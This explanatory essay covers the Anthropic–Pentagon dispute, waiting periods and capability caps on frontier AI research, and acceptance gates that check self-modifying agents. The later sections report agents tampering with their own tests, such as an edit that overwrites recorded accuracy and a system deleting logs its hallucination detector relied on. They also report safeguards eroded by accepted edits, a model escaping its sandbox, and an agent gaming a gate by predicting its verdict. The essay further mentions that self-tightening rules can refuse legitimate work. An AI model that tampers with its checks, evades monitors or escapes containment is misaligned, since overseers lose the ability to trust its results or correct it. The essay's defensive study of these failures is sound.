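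The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) saw the same events as a failed contract negotiation. It reasoned that the department could not be sure Claude would perform when needed, because Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks and Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users requested. On the majority's reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the other law is worded differently.

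That explains how one designation could fall while the other stood, but it does not resolve the disagreement over why the department acted. The two courts reached inconsistent findings on whether the government was retaliating, according to the law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

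The appeals ruling bears on any product that its supplier can change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, as almost every software company can. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now exclude a supplier merely for being able to send updates or to cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen Henderson similarly objected in her dissent that the government could exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. The majority was right, though, that a customer who connects a model to its systems comes to depend on whoever can retrain it.

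Federal purchasing rules can extend such a refusal to contractors. Before excluding a supplier under the law at issue in Washington, the head of an agency must determine in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency can postpone both in an emergency, as Hegseth did. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, then prohibits contractors from using the excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this covers a contractor's accounting software if Claude runs inside it. Since the answer is unclear, some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because of a dispute they had no part in, whatever they think of the products.

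### Seven months to remove one model

Six months was an ambitious deadline. Certifying a replacement system for military networks can take 12 to 18 months, a contractor's chief executive said in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and target weapons, relied on instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Staff went back to doing some simpler work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel.

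*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the work in Maven had moved months earlier. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the military was still using it a week before the department announced that it had stopped. That announcement came about seven months after Hegseth's order. If insiders could disagree about whether the military's main intelligence platform still ran on Claude, an ordinary company may struggle to find every place where it uses a model.

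The staff did not all cooperate. Military Times found some users complying slowly and others preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. In September one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether any of this was government work, but a tool that seems 12 times as fast would obviously tempt staff to use it unofficially. Another official had refused to see any work that staff had not put through AI at least once, so people on that team can't abstain, whatever their own judgment.

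The department's refusal freed it from the two restrictions and from its dependence on a single supplier, a dependence that Michael called a mistake in its own right. It also showed that a deeply embedded model can be removed faster than some contractors expected if replacements are available. But the department did not reduce its use of AI. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael praised the newer models in Maven. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two kinds of use but did not prevent the military from turning to other suppliers.

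Losing the contract did not visibly hurt Anthropic either. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had climbed past $900 billion since the exclusion, about 4,500 times the value of the $200 million contract. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that many customers would have to leave before a leading developer had to slow down. The case can't settle whether institutions usually set the pace of adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because their argument explicitly excludes military AI. It does show that a customer with great power over which system it uses can have very little over how quickly developers build new ones.

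### Refusing part of a system

A customer can use a system for some tasks and refuse it for others. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations decide in advance where people should work without AI and build those limits into the software. Bhatt and Sargeant call this algorithmic resignation. The software may withhold its answer in some cases and show it with a warning in others.

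Limits on a system's use can depend on the confidence level of its output, who is using it, or professional rules. A hospital might give junior doctors more AI assistance than senior ones. A law firm might let paralegals use ChatGPT for routine tasks but keep it out of its attorneys' legal advice.

Suppose an office has to decide 1,000 benefit claims, and its staff get 80% of them right. An AI system is confident about 800 claims and gets 95% of those right, but it manages only 60% on the other 200. The numbers of correct decisions are then:

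- **Staff decide everything:** 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- **AI decides everything:** 0.95 × 800 + 0.60 × 200 = 880
- **AI decides only when it is confident:** 0.95 × 800 + 0.80 × 200 = 920

The calculation generously assumes that staff do as well on the 200 difficult claims as on the rest. But dividing the work still beats leaving everything to the AI as long as staff get more than 60% of the difficult claims right. The system must also tend to be less confident when it is wrong, or the software can't pick out the claims that staff should handle.

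Withholding an AI's answer may work better than asking people to treat it with caution. Bhatt and Sargeant cite research in which people who relied too heavily on AI did worse than either the person or the system would have done alone. Hiding the answer can also help with legal compliance, because an official who never sees it has to make the decision herself. European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect individuals, and a decision may count as solely automated even if a person is involved, when that person can't influence the result.

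Partial abstention still depends on the people who run it. Bhatt and Sargeant warn that managers and employees may want more AI use than the organisation's owners do. Staff facing a long queue of claims have a reason to lower the confidence threshold and let the software decide more of them. Partial abstention also takes more work than a complete refusal, because someone has to assess each use separately. Hegseth chose a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of a review of each system that used Claude, and the appeals court accepted that such a review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty.

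Updates can also make the threshold unreliable. The benefits office chose it by measuring how one version of the system performed. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may be confident about different claims and wrong about more of them. If the supplier retrained as often as Keeta did, someone would have to repeat the measurement after every round. The office's contract could require staff to decide every claim after an update until someone has checked the new version's error rate.

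## Can developers hold back a new model from building its successor?

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule for its own research that a new model may not immediately take over the work of building the next one. The rule resembles the one that would protect the benefits office. Once a company has trained a model, someone has to decide whether its researchers may use it to write training code and run experiments. This is an adoption decision, even though nobody signs a contract and outsiders may not learn of it for months.

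A developer is well placed to decide carefully whether a new model should build its successor, because it has the authority to say no and the previous model is already doing the same job. But nobody knows much about a model that finished training last week, and competition leaves little time to learn more. A waiting period, during which the company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones, would provide some of that time.

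### Anthropic's wait and its delayed training run

For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at developing later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the rule on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The ban doesn't cover safety work, so staff can spend the two weeks testing the new model while they continue capability research with the older one. The two kinds of work can overlap. For example, a tool that explains why a training run went wrong helps with safety and also improves the next run, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the ban covers it.

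Two weeks may be too short to learn much. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have problems that brief tests miss, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. The wait also ends on the fifteenth day whatever the testers have found, so if they need longer, the company has to decide separately to hold the model back. Anthropic has done this at least once, when it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

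Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

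All of this is voluntary, and Amodei wants a law that would bind every frontier developer to a longer wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which the wait would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days" and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. The wait would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which he notes have been common among developers for years.

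### How much time would a wait buy?

A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because research continues with the old model. Suppose that the next model needs 60 days of research with the new model's help, and that the old model works at half the new one's speed. In a wait of w days, the old model does what the new one would have done in w/2 days. That leaves 60 − w/2 days of work for the new model, so the total is

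w + (60 − w/2) = 60 + w/2 days

| Length of wait | Work the old model completes, in new-model days | Work left when the wait ends | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 days |
| 14 days | 7 | 53 | 67 days |
| 60 days | 30 | 30 | 90 days |
| 90 days | 45 | 15 | 105 days |

Anthropic's 14 days would therefore cost it one week, and the longest wait in Amodei's initial range would cost a month and a half.

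These numbers are invented, and the half-speed assumption matters most. If the old model works at a fraction s of the new one's speed, a wait of w days delays the work by (1 − s) × w days. A 60-day wait causes a delay of six days if the old model is 90% as fast, but 54 days if it is 10% as fast. The same wait therefore causes the longest delay after a big jump in capability, which is also when a developer has most reason to be careful.

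The formula stops working when the wait reaches 120 days, because by then the old model has finished all the research alone and the company can train the successor without having used the new model. The research therefore takes at most 120 days in this example, however long the wait. That maximum will fall if AI speeds up research further. If research for the successor took only 20 days with the new model, the old one could finish it in 40, and a 60-day wait would add only 20 days.

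The example also ignores the time it takes to train a model. It assumes that research speed depends only on which model does the work, although researchers also wait for chips, and that the new model can take over halfway through without losing anything. It covers only one generation, whereas a law would impose a wait on one model after another.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates the repeated version with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. At the invented rate of 30 days lost per generation, a 126-day delay would take about four generations to accumulate. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of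 AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that there is now plenty to study. But Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide an extra year or two. At their ratio of 126 days' delay for 60 days' waiting, even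 a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months. It would probably take longer, since each day of waiting produced less delay in their 60-day case than in their 14-day one.

In Lifland's model, postponing the pretraining run has an even smaller effect. It delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continued during those six weeks, so the run can use better methods than it would have used in November. The 18,000 repairs may turn out to be more useful than the delay, but a forecast of capabilities does not include them.

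### Which models would a rule cover?

A developer could get around a loosely written law by giving its researchers a series of slightly improved versions, none of them "significantly" better than the one before. The design by annawang instead compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until one triggers the rule.

Under the same design, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The waiting period starts when the auditor receives the hash, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The period might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. The design would let developers keep training the model in the meantime, because annawang worries that they would otherwise submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named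 version against a specific threat, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research. Nine months is far longer than the 120-day ceiling in the worked example, so a new model there would never help build its immediate successor.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes replacing the time-based rule with one that lets companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then examine the models doing that research. But a developer in a hurry would have a new reason to release a model before it was ready. On the other hand, a company that paused its public releases, as Anthropic recently did, would automatically pause the new model's use in research too.

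### A limit on capability instead of time

A waiting period slows the loop but doesn't require anyone to stop. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a stopping point in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a common limit and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He hopes a first limit would lead to a framework for setting later ones.

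Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. If p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th in a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)]

On OpenAI's internal code, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but says he does not know what they will be.

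He is most worried about AI making discoveries in pretraining itself. He thinks these could arrive as early as 2027, as suddenly as the mathematical results did, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on the model's score has a clear advantage here because it applies however much of the research AI did, so nobody has to establish whether a key idea came from a researcher or from Codex.

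The main weakness of a perplexity cap is that developers also improve models after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without changing its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have done little to slow progress over those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this kind of progress using models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, they improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, which suggests that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

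Companies would also need a common measure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. The laboratories train on different data and test on different texts, and OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its private code for testing. Pachocki believes that developers could solve this if they agreed to be open with one another. But he did not name a first limit or a date for one, according to Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, so developers do not yet have a threshold to accept or reject.

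Amodei also supports blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would slow the old model's work as well as the new one's, whereas a waiting period sets developers back little because the old model can keep working.

### Would one company's restraint matter?

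Anthropic argued in June that a unilateral pause mainly changes who leads. The small gaps between companies make this plausible. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay that rivals did not match would halve its lead.

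Amodei's September plan therefore depends on other companies and governments taking part. Outside evaluators embedded in each company would check that it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if each side could check the other's compliance. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which is a much smaller commitment than a joint slowdown.

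He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible. They do not think anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. If making it safe takes many years, the American lead over China is far too short for a domestic slowdown to be enough. A pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

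The two sides disagree most about how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right that good choices can soon make the risks very small, a pause would give up part of a valuable lead for little benefit. If Lifland is right, the lead will run out before the work is finished, and using some of it to negotiate is a reasonable gamble, though a failed negotiation would leave the United States with less time than it had before. Amodei's target of an extra year or two is longer than the lead he describes, so he would need China to slow down as well, or the United States to slow it down by restricting its supply of chips.

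Mowshowitz thinks the argument about China is weaker than Amodei suggests, since it counts only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would realise in time if it could not. Without that explanation, the promise to stop is hard to rely on, because the people who would have to notice the danger now believe they can manage it.

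Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the strategy of leading the field so that rivals copy its safety practices. By staying ahead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build more powerful models faster. Amodei admits this tension and concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could hold its models back for longer and still have some influence on its rivals.

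### How much power would regulators gain?

Amodei would let the government block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their commercial release. Together with the discretion to lengthen waiting periods, this would give officials great power over individual companies. An agency that could extend a 60-day wait to 200 days for one developer's model could decide which company had the best tools for its research. One federal court ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was retaliation, which gives some reason to worry that officials would misuse this power.

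Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give the government this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products. A period fixed in law would leave less room for favouritism than an agency's discretion, but legislators would have to amend it whenever research sped up.

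Another suspicion is that the rules would serve Anthropic. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted to lock in the company's dominance. Expensive tests could have that effect, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The objection is weaker against a waiting period, which applies to models that advance the frontier and so most restricts whichever company is ahead.

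### Have rivals slowed down?

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had done so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, which contrasted this with an acceleration at Meta. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers would hardly have noticed the slowdown.

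In September Pachocki wrote in an essay for OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the same month that the company might slow down together with its rivals, although agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so an outsider could not easily have told whether a slowdown was due to caution or to the shortage.

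Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Restraint has not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, only 11 days after they were listed. One day's trading is weak evidence, and a rival pulling ahead during the six-week delay would test investors' patience more.

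Britain wants an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced, also on 30 November, that the country would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a natural place to attempt the coordination that Amodei and Lifland want. The proposal has four guardrails:

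- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four sets a waiting period or a capability limit. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards would slow developers down only if they included something an inspector could check, such as a number of days or a maximum score.

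## Can each change a system makes to itself be checked before it takes effect?

A waiting period or a capability limit applies to a whole new model, but systems like Keeta's customer-service model or the hyperagents change much more often. An acceptance gate checks their changes one at a time.

The idea of checking each change before it takes effect is older than today's language models. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) traces it to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Practical successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with test scores, which give a much weaker guarantee. Even a crude test is useful, though, because it can reject edits that break the agent. In the run that *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyses, only 49% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's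 attempts to edit itself for a software-repair benchmark produced an agent that worked at all.

### How a gate works

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, describe a gate for agents that write rules for themselves. The model's weights stay fixed, and the rules are notes that the agent can look up in later tasks. Each rule goes through six steps:

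1. Software scores the agent's work after every turn. If progress stalls or falls, and a closer check confirms a fault, it records the session as a failure.
2. The agent reads the evidence and writes a rule in a separate workspace. The rule applies only provisionally, since nobody can measure the effect of a rule that is not in use.
3. The gate replays up to three past failures of the same kind with the new rule in force.
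4. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent had done something well.
5. The gate keeps or rejects the rule.
6. For each rule it keeps, the gate logs the case and the improvement that justified it. The rule is ordinary text outside the model, so a person or the software can remove it later.

Let Δ be the difference between a replay and the original session on a score from 0 to 1. The gate keeps a rule only if

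Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failure case, and

Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

A rule that breaks the second condition fails however much it improves the target.

Across 16 runs, covering three families of benchmarks and four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Of the rejections, 383 were decided by replay. In 211 of those (55%), the rule fixed the failure it was written for but damaged something that used to work. The other 172 rules did not fix their target. Counting the 420 rules that passed replay, 631 fixed their target, and one in three of those caused damage that the gate detected.

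The true proportion could be higher, because the gate checked at most two protected cases at a time. It could also be lower, because an agent's performance varies between attempts, so a small drop in one replay may be chance.

Changes can't always be tested by replay. On one benchmark, testing a rule this way would have required rebuilding the whole environment, so the gate monitored the next three sessions instead and checked no protected cases. It rejected no rules in any of the four runs on that benchmark.

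Agents with the gate completed more of their tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The agents without the gate also had no self-written rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from testing the rules and how much from having them. The process made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, which would be a serious problem for a product with customers waiting.

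### Keeping a system away from its own tests

An agent that can edit the tests used to check its changes can make any change pass. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a long and mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the agent's recorded accuracy with a perfect score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that both proposes and accepts updates ends up in a self-confirming loop.

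Wang, Zhang and Shao had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, search the published records of several self-improving systems for tampering. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of the hyperagents' rounds. Some problems from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents, after 80 to 100 rounds.

These percentages may be too high. In trials with planted edits, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm 48% of the time. The definition of tampering is also broad, covering incomplete records as well as false scores. The hyperagents researchers had kept their main evaluator out of the agents' reach, so the flags alone don't mean the published results are wrong. The persistence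 of early problems is more worrying than the exact rate, because a gate that compares each version only with its parent won't detect a fault that both contain.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on.

Engineers can prevent much of this with ordinary file permissions. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent that edits the scaffold can write only inside its own workspace. It can read the test program, the logs and the model settings but not change them, so it cannot raise its score by disabling a test or switching to a stronger model. It must also predict which tasks each edit will fix or break, and whether the edit stays depends on the next round's results.

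*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also recommends that a modified scaffold never give itself wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. Otherwise an agent could make a harmless-looking edit that widens its access, then use that access in a later edit to reach the tests.

Sometimes the tests have to change, for example when every version gets full marks. After the change, a higher score may reflect an easier test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests running the old and new tests on the same frozen set of candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve, but each new evaluator has to pass a check against independent correct answers before it replaces the old one.

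Separation has a theoretical limit too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an agent that can predict an automatic gate's verdict. The agent could write a program that predicts whether the gate will accept it, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Either verdict would be wrong, so no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be right about every possible program. The proof does not show that real agents will write such programs, but it is a good reason to keep some tests hidden, since an agent can't easily predict the result of a test it hasn't seen.

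### When every edit passes and the system gets worse

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model repeatedly improves another agent's scaffold. Its gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had already solved. In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled simulated conversations for a telecoms company. From round 2 to round 6, each accepted edit added another reminder to the agent's instructions. Its compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. An AI reviewer noticed that the last five edits were all of the same kind, but approved a sixth. Compliance dropped to 80.7%, then recovered by round 9 after the system replaced the reminders.

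The gate missed the problem because it recorded only whether the agent passed each task, and the agent passed if either of two attempts succeeded. Suppose that conflicting reminders cut its chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 70%. Its chance of passing would fall only from 99% to 91%, so the gate would usually record no loss.

The decline was much larger on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of research. An agent running on GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. When the system could keep several scaffolds and send each task to the most suitable one, the agent finished at 87.4%. Much of the decline apparently came from using one set of instructions for tasks with conflicting requirements.

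Tayebati and colleagues saw a smaller decline. In one run, the gated agent began 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent and finished 0.016 behind, while its approved rules grew from 13 to 70. Their second check replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it could not detect a small loss spread across tasks outside those cases.

A gate can even permit a large decline by design. Suppose an agent scores 90 out of 100, and its gate tolerates a one-point loss so as not to reject good edits over random variation. If S(n) is the score after n accepted edits, comparing each version with the previous one guarantees only that

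S(n) ≥ S(0) − n

whereas comparing each version with the original guarantees that

S(n) ≥ S(0) − 1

| Accepted edits | Lowest possible score, compared with the previous version | Lowest possible score, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 5 | 85 | 89 |
| 20 | 70 | 89 |

In the worst case, 20 edits could each pass the first gate and together lower the agent's score by 20 points, while the second gate would prevent the score from falling more than one point below its fixed baseline. Both figures assume that the tests measure the score exactly. Even under the second gate, an agent that had improved to 97 could fall back to 89. A better gate would raise the baseline after each confirmed improvement and never lower it.

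Limits on cost can drift in the same way. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose gate lets each new version cost up to 1.5 times as much to run as the current one. Five edits in a row at that limit would make the agent about 7.6 times as expensive to run.

### Luck and averages

Removing the one-point allowance would not stop the drift, because test scores vary by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score. Small language models revised their own prompts, and each revision was scored on the same 40 maths problems. When one available change was a real improvement and many others were useless, 30% to 42% of the changes the rule accepted did not help on new problems. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run.

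PACE treats each decision as a series of bets. It gives the old and new versions the same problems and ignores any on which they do equally well. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old version is right. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one early loss. A change that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. In the test with one real improvement, PACE accepted only that improvement.

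The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so up to five of every 100 useless proposals could still pass on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead divides a single error budget among all edits, giving each a smaller share than the last, so the total risk stays bounded however long the agent runs. But ZayxShawn found that another method of controlling errors across rounds was sometimes so strict that it missed the real improvement.

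An average score can also rise while an agent loses individual abilities. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose edits were accepted on average score alone. Across five benchmarks and four models, the agents lost between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks they had already solved. The paper's alternative gate compares the versions task by task and accepts an edit only if wins reliably outnumber losses. Eight wins and no losses would pass, but five wins and three losses would not, because an edit with no real effect would do at least that well 36% of the time. This gate reduced the share of solved tasks lost in 19 of the 20 settings and made no difference in the other.

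Gates can check changes to weights as well as text. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that acts in a physical or simulated environment edited its own weights overnight and kept the edits from only one night. On the fourth night, its own tests showed a small gain, but a reserved set of tasks did not confirm it, so the agent discarded the edit.

### How safeguards can disappear

An agent often has several overlapping safeguards against the same harm. If an edit removes one, the others still prevent the harm, so a gate that tests only current behaviour does not detect the loss. In hundreds of improvement loops, So and colleagues studied this problem, mostly by deliberately proposing such deletions. Some gates accepted deletions by chance, and others because the deletions improved the agent's task performance, so safeguards could be lost without anyone intending harm. The loss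 became visible later, when a weaker model that needed the missing safeguards took over the same scaffold.

Larger tests can also detect smaller gains from dropping a safeguard that slows the agent down, so they do not fully solve the problem. To reduce the risk, So and colleagues recommend keeping safety instructions where the agent cannot change them, testing what would happen if one safeguard failed, and repeating the safety checks whenever the underlying model changes. They designed their experiments to expose the mechanism, so the results do not show how often it occurs in real products.

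A gate can also fail because conditions have changed since its tests were run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested agents that handle permissions, then introduced a new way for someone to lose permission. Some programs that had passed every earlier test became unsafe. They often stayed in use because of their old scores, even though the archive already held a correct alternative. Retesting the archived programs under the new conditions fixed this on the original tests, but some failures remained on new combinations of events.

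If the current version is failing and every proposed replacement also fails, a gate that keeps the current version by default lets the unsafe behaviour continue. The gate needs another option, such as reverting to an earlier version that passes today's tests or pausing the system until a version passes. A developer who uses the original program as a fixed baseline should also keep that program and rerun it under current conditions, because its old score may no longer be valid.

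### What can a person add?

Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,306 rules in the self-healing experiment would take a person 384 hours. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and reviewing every change a system makes to itself would create the same problem. People can achieve more with decisions that apply to many changes at once, such as what the tests measure, what the system may alter and which changes need a person's approval.

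In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) writes the tests for a new capability before building it, so the system cannot choose a convenient standard. Soni also checks the safety tests by running them on deliberately broken versions, which they must catch. The system can change only its policy rules. It can make them stricter by itself, but a person must approve any change that loosens them.

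That uses a reviewer's time efficiently, and it resembles how some regulators approve a range of product changes in advance. But a system that keeps tightening its rules may end up refusing legitimate work, so the tests also need to include tasks it should complete. The evidence is also limited, because Soni both built and tested the system.

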